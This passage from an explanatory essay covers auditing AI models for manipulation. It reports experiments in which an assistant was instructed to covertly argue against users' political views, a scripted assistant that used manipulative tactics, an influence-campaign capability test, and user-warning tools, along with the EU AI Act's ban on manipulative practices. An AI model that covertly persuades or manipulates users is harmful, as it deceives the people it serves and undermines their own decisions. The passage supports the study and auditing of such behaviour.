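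The effects also varied by country. Effects in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an audit's findings in one country may not hold in another.

Participants were more likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. These comparisons were exploratory and weren't corrected for the number of tests. The model may also have turned to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and its failure.

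### Do tactic labels predict what people do?

The same difficulty arises when people do the persuading. Petrova and colleagues used their labels for 1,017 charity conversations to predict which ones ended in a donation. They measured the improvement over simply predicting the average donation rate every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{labels}}}{\ln L_{\text{average}}}$$

Each $L$ is the probability that a set of predictions gives to what actually happened. The result would be 0 if the labels were useless and 1 if they predicted every donation perfectly. The broad categories of tactic scored about 0.015.

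In other words, using the categories to tell a conversation that led to a donation from one that didn't would give the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding the listener's sentiment and interest raised the first measure to 0.082, which is still low.

The score is low partly because most conversations contained four or five tactics, often the same ones. A tactic that nearly everyone uses can't explain why only some people give. The order, wording and combination of tactics may also matter, but the test didn't include them.

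Guilt appeals may also be associated with far fewer donations mainly because persuaders tried them late in the conversation, after the listener had already refused. The donation rate was 56% in conversations without a guilt appeal, 46% when the first guilt appeal came early, 34% when it came in the middle and 16% when it came late. Only the rate for late appeals differed clearly from 56%.

The opposite problem may affect reciprocity. In conversations where the persuader offered something in return, 72% of listeners donated, compared with 52% in the others. But in one of the examples, the listener had apparently already agreed when the persuader wrote, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself."

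To find out what effect a tactic has, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it, as in the goodbye experiment. An auditor with only conversation logs can report which tactics accompany bad outcomes, and that may be a good way to choose which tactics to test.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A tactic that works in an experiment may also reach few people in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured exposure and effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

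The eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the covert arguments rarely came up. The researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app to create more openings, but the assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

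Low exposure only partly explains the small effect of the covert instructions. Among people who received an argument because of those instructions, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views moved no further. A passing remark in a chat about something else probably persuades people only weakly.

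This suggests that an audit should report how often a tactic appears, how many users encounter it, and how much of it they see. It should also record what each user believed. Because the assistant argued against each person's view, the conversations together contained arguments both for and against basic income. An auditor who pooled them might conclude that the assistant was balanced. Sending the same question from two test users with opposite opinions would show the pattern much better.

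The researchers argue that independent audits could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the text. That is true in principle, but a random sample of 100 conversations would probably contain only three or four mentions of basic income, which would be easy to dismiss as ordinary remarks. Auditors would be more likely to detect a change by repeating the same relevant questions over time. Users also noticed a difference. They rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

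The political study covered one low-profile issue and used deliberately restrained instructions, so it doesn't show that covert influence is always weak. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, hidden promotion nearly doubled the share of people who chose a promoted book. Those shoppers were already choosing a book when the chatbot promoted one, whereas most conversations in the political study were not about the issue being promoted.

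### Warning people during a conversation

An auditor could give users a classifier that works while they chat, instead of publishing its results later. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool of this kind, in which an animated dog warns users about five of DarkBench's six categories, all except user retention.

In one study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant scripted to use manipulative tactics. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, two received warnings as the tactics appeared, and one received neither. In each pair, one group also had to respond to a prompt before continuing.

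Without help, people followed the assistant's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Immediate warnings that required no response lowered this to 53.7%, and no other version of the tool had a statistically significant effect. When people had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

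The warnings changed participants' behavior but did not make them noticeably better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged sycophantic replies only 4% of the time and followed the recommendations that came with those replies 77% of the time. So asking users whether an assistant has manipulated them is not a reliable way to audit it.

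Following less advice is an improvement only if the advice was bad. A tool that made people suspicious of everything would also make them follow less advice. This is a practical concern because when a tactic is rare, most warnings about it can be false alarms, even with a fairly accurate classifier. A fuller test would include honest recommendations and check whether people still followed them.

### What developers and the law prohibit

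Several developers now mention manipulation or related risks in their public documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite a Meta model card, Anthropic's research on persuasion, and OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues' method produced the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3.

These documents address more than one danger. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent but not the latest Anthropic model, reports a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and other obstacles. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage people from voting. The test is meant to measure capability, so it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests.

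That version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. The company cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. The result concerns a malicious operator's use of the model against the public, so it doesn't show whether the released assistant flatters or pressures its own users. A weak model in a companion app might fail the campaign test and still pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

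In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the ban, although Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's briefing, describes them as non-binding. Three conditions matter most for an audit:

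- **The technique.** The practice must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability. EPR, a network of disability service providers, lists the vulnerabilities as age, disability and a specific social or economic situation.
- **The effect on behaviour.** According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the banned manipulative strategies are ones that "materially distort user behavior".
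- **The harm.** The practice must cause significant harm or be likely to. Akbulut and colleagues used a broader definition in their experiments, partly because it would be unethical to inflict serious harm on participants.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when a company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. This makes the ban easier to apply to tactics that a model learned in training.

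A tactic count mainly helps with the first condition. It can show how often an assistant uses a certain kind of wording and whether that rate is higher than in another assistant or an earlier version. It can't show that a claim is false, that the wording changed anyone's decision, or that the decision hurt them.

The airlines' records could establish that the ticket seller deceives customers about seats, and a randomised comparison could show whether the deception leads them to book. Buying a ticket a week too early might still not count as significant harm. There could be a stronger case against a companion app that keeps an isolated teenager talking late every night. But the goodbye experiment measured a single conversation with adults, so a regulator would need evidence about repeated use by teenagers.
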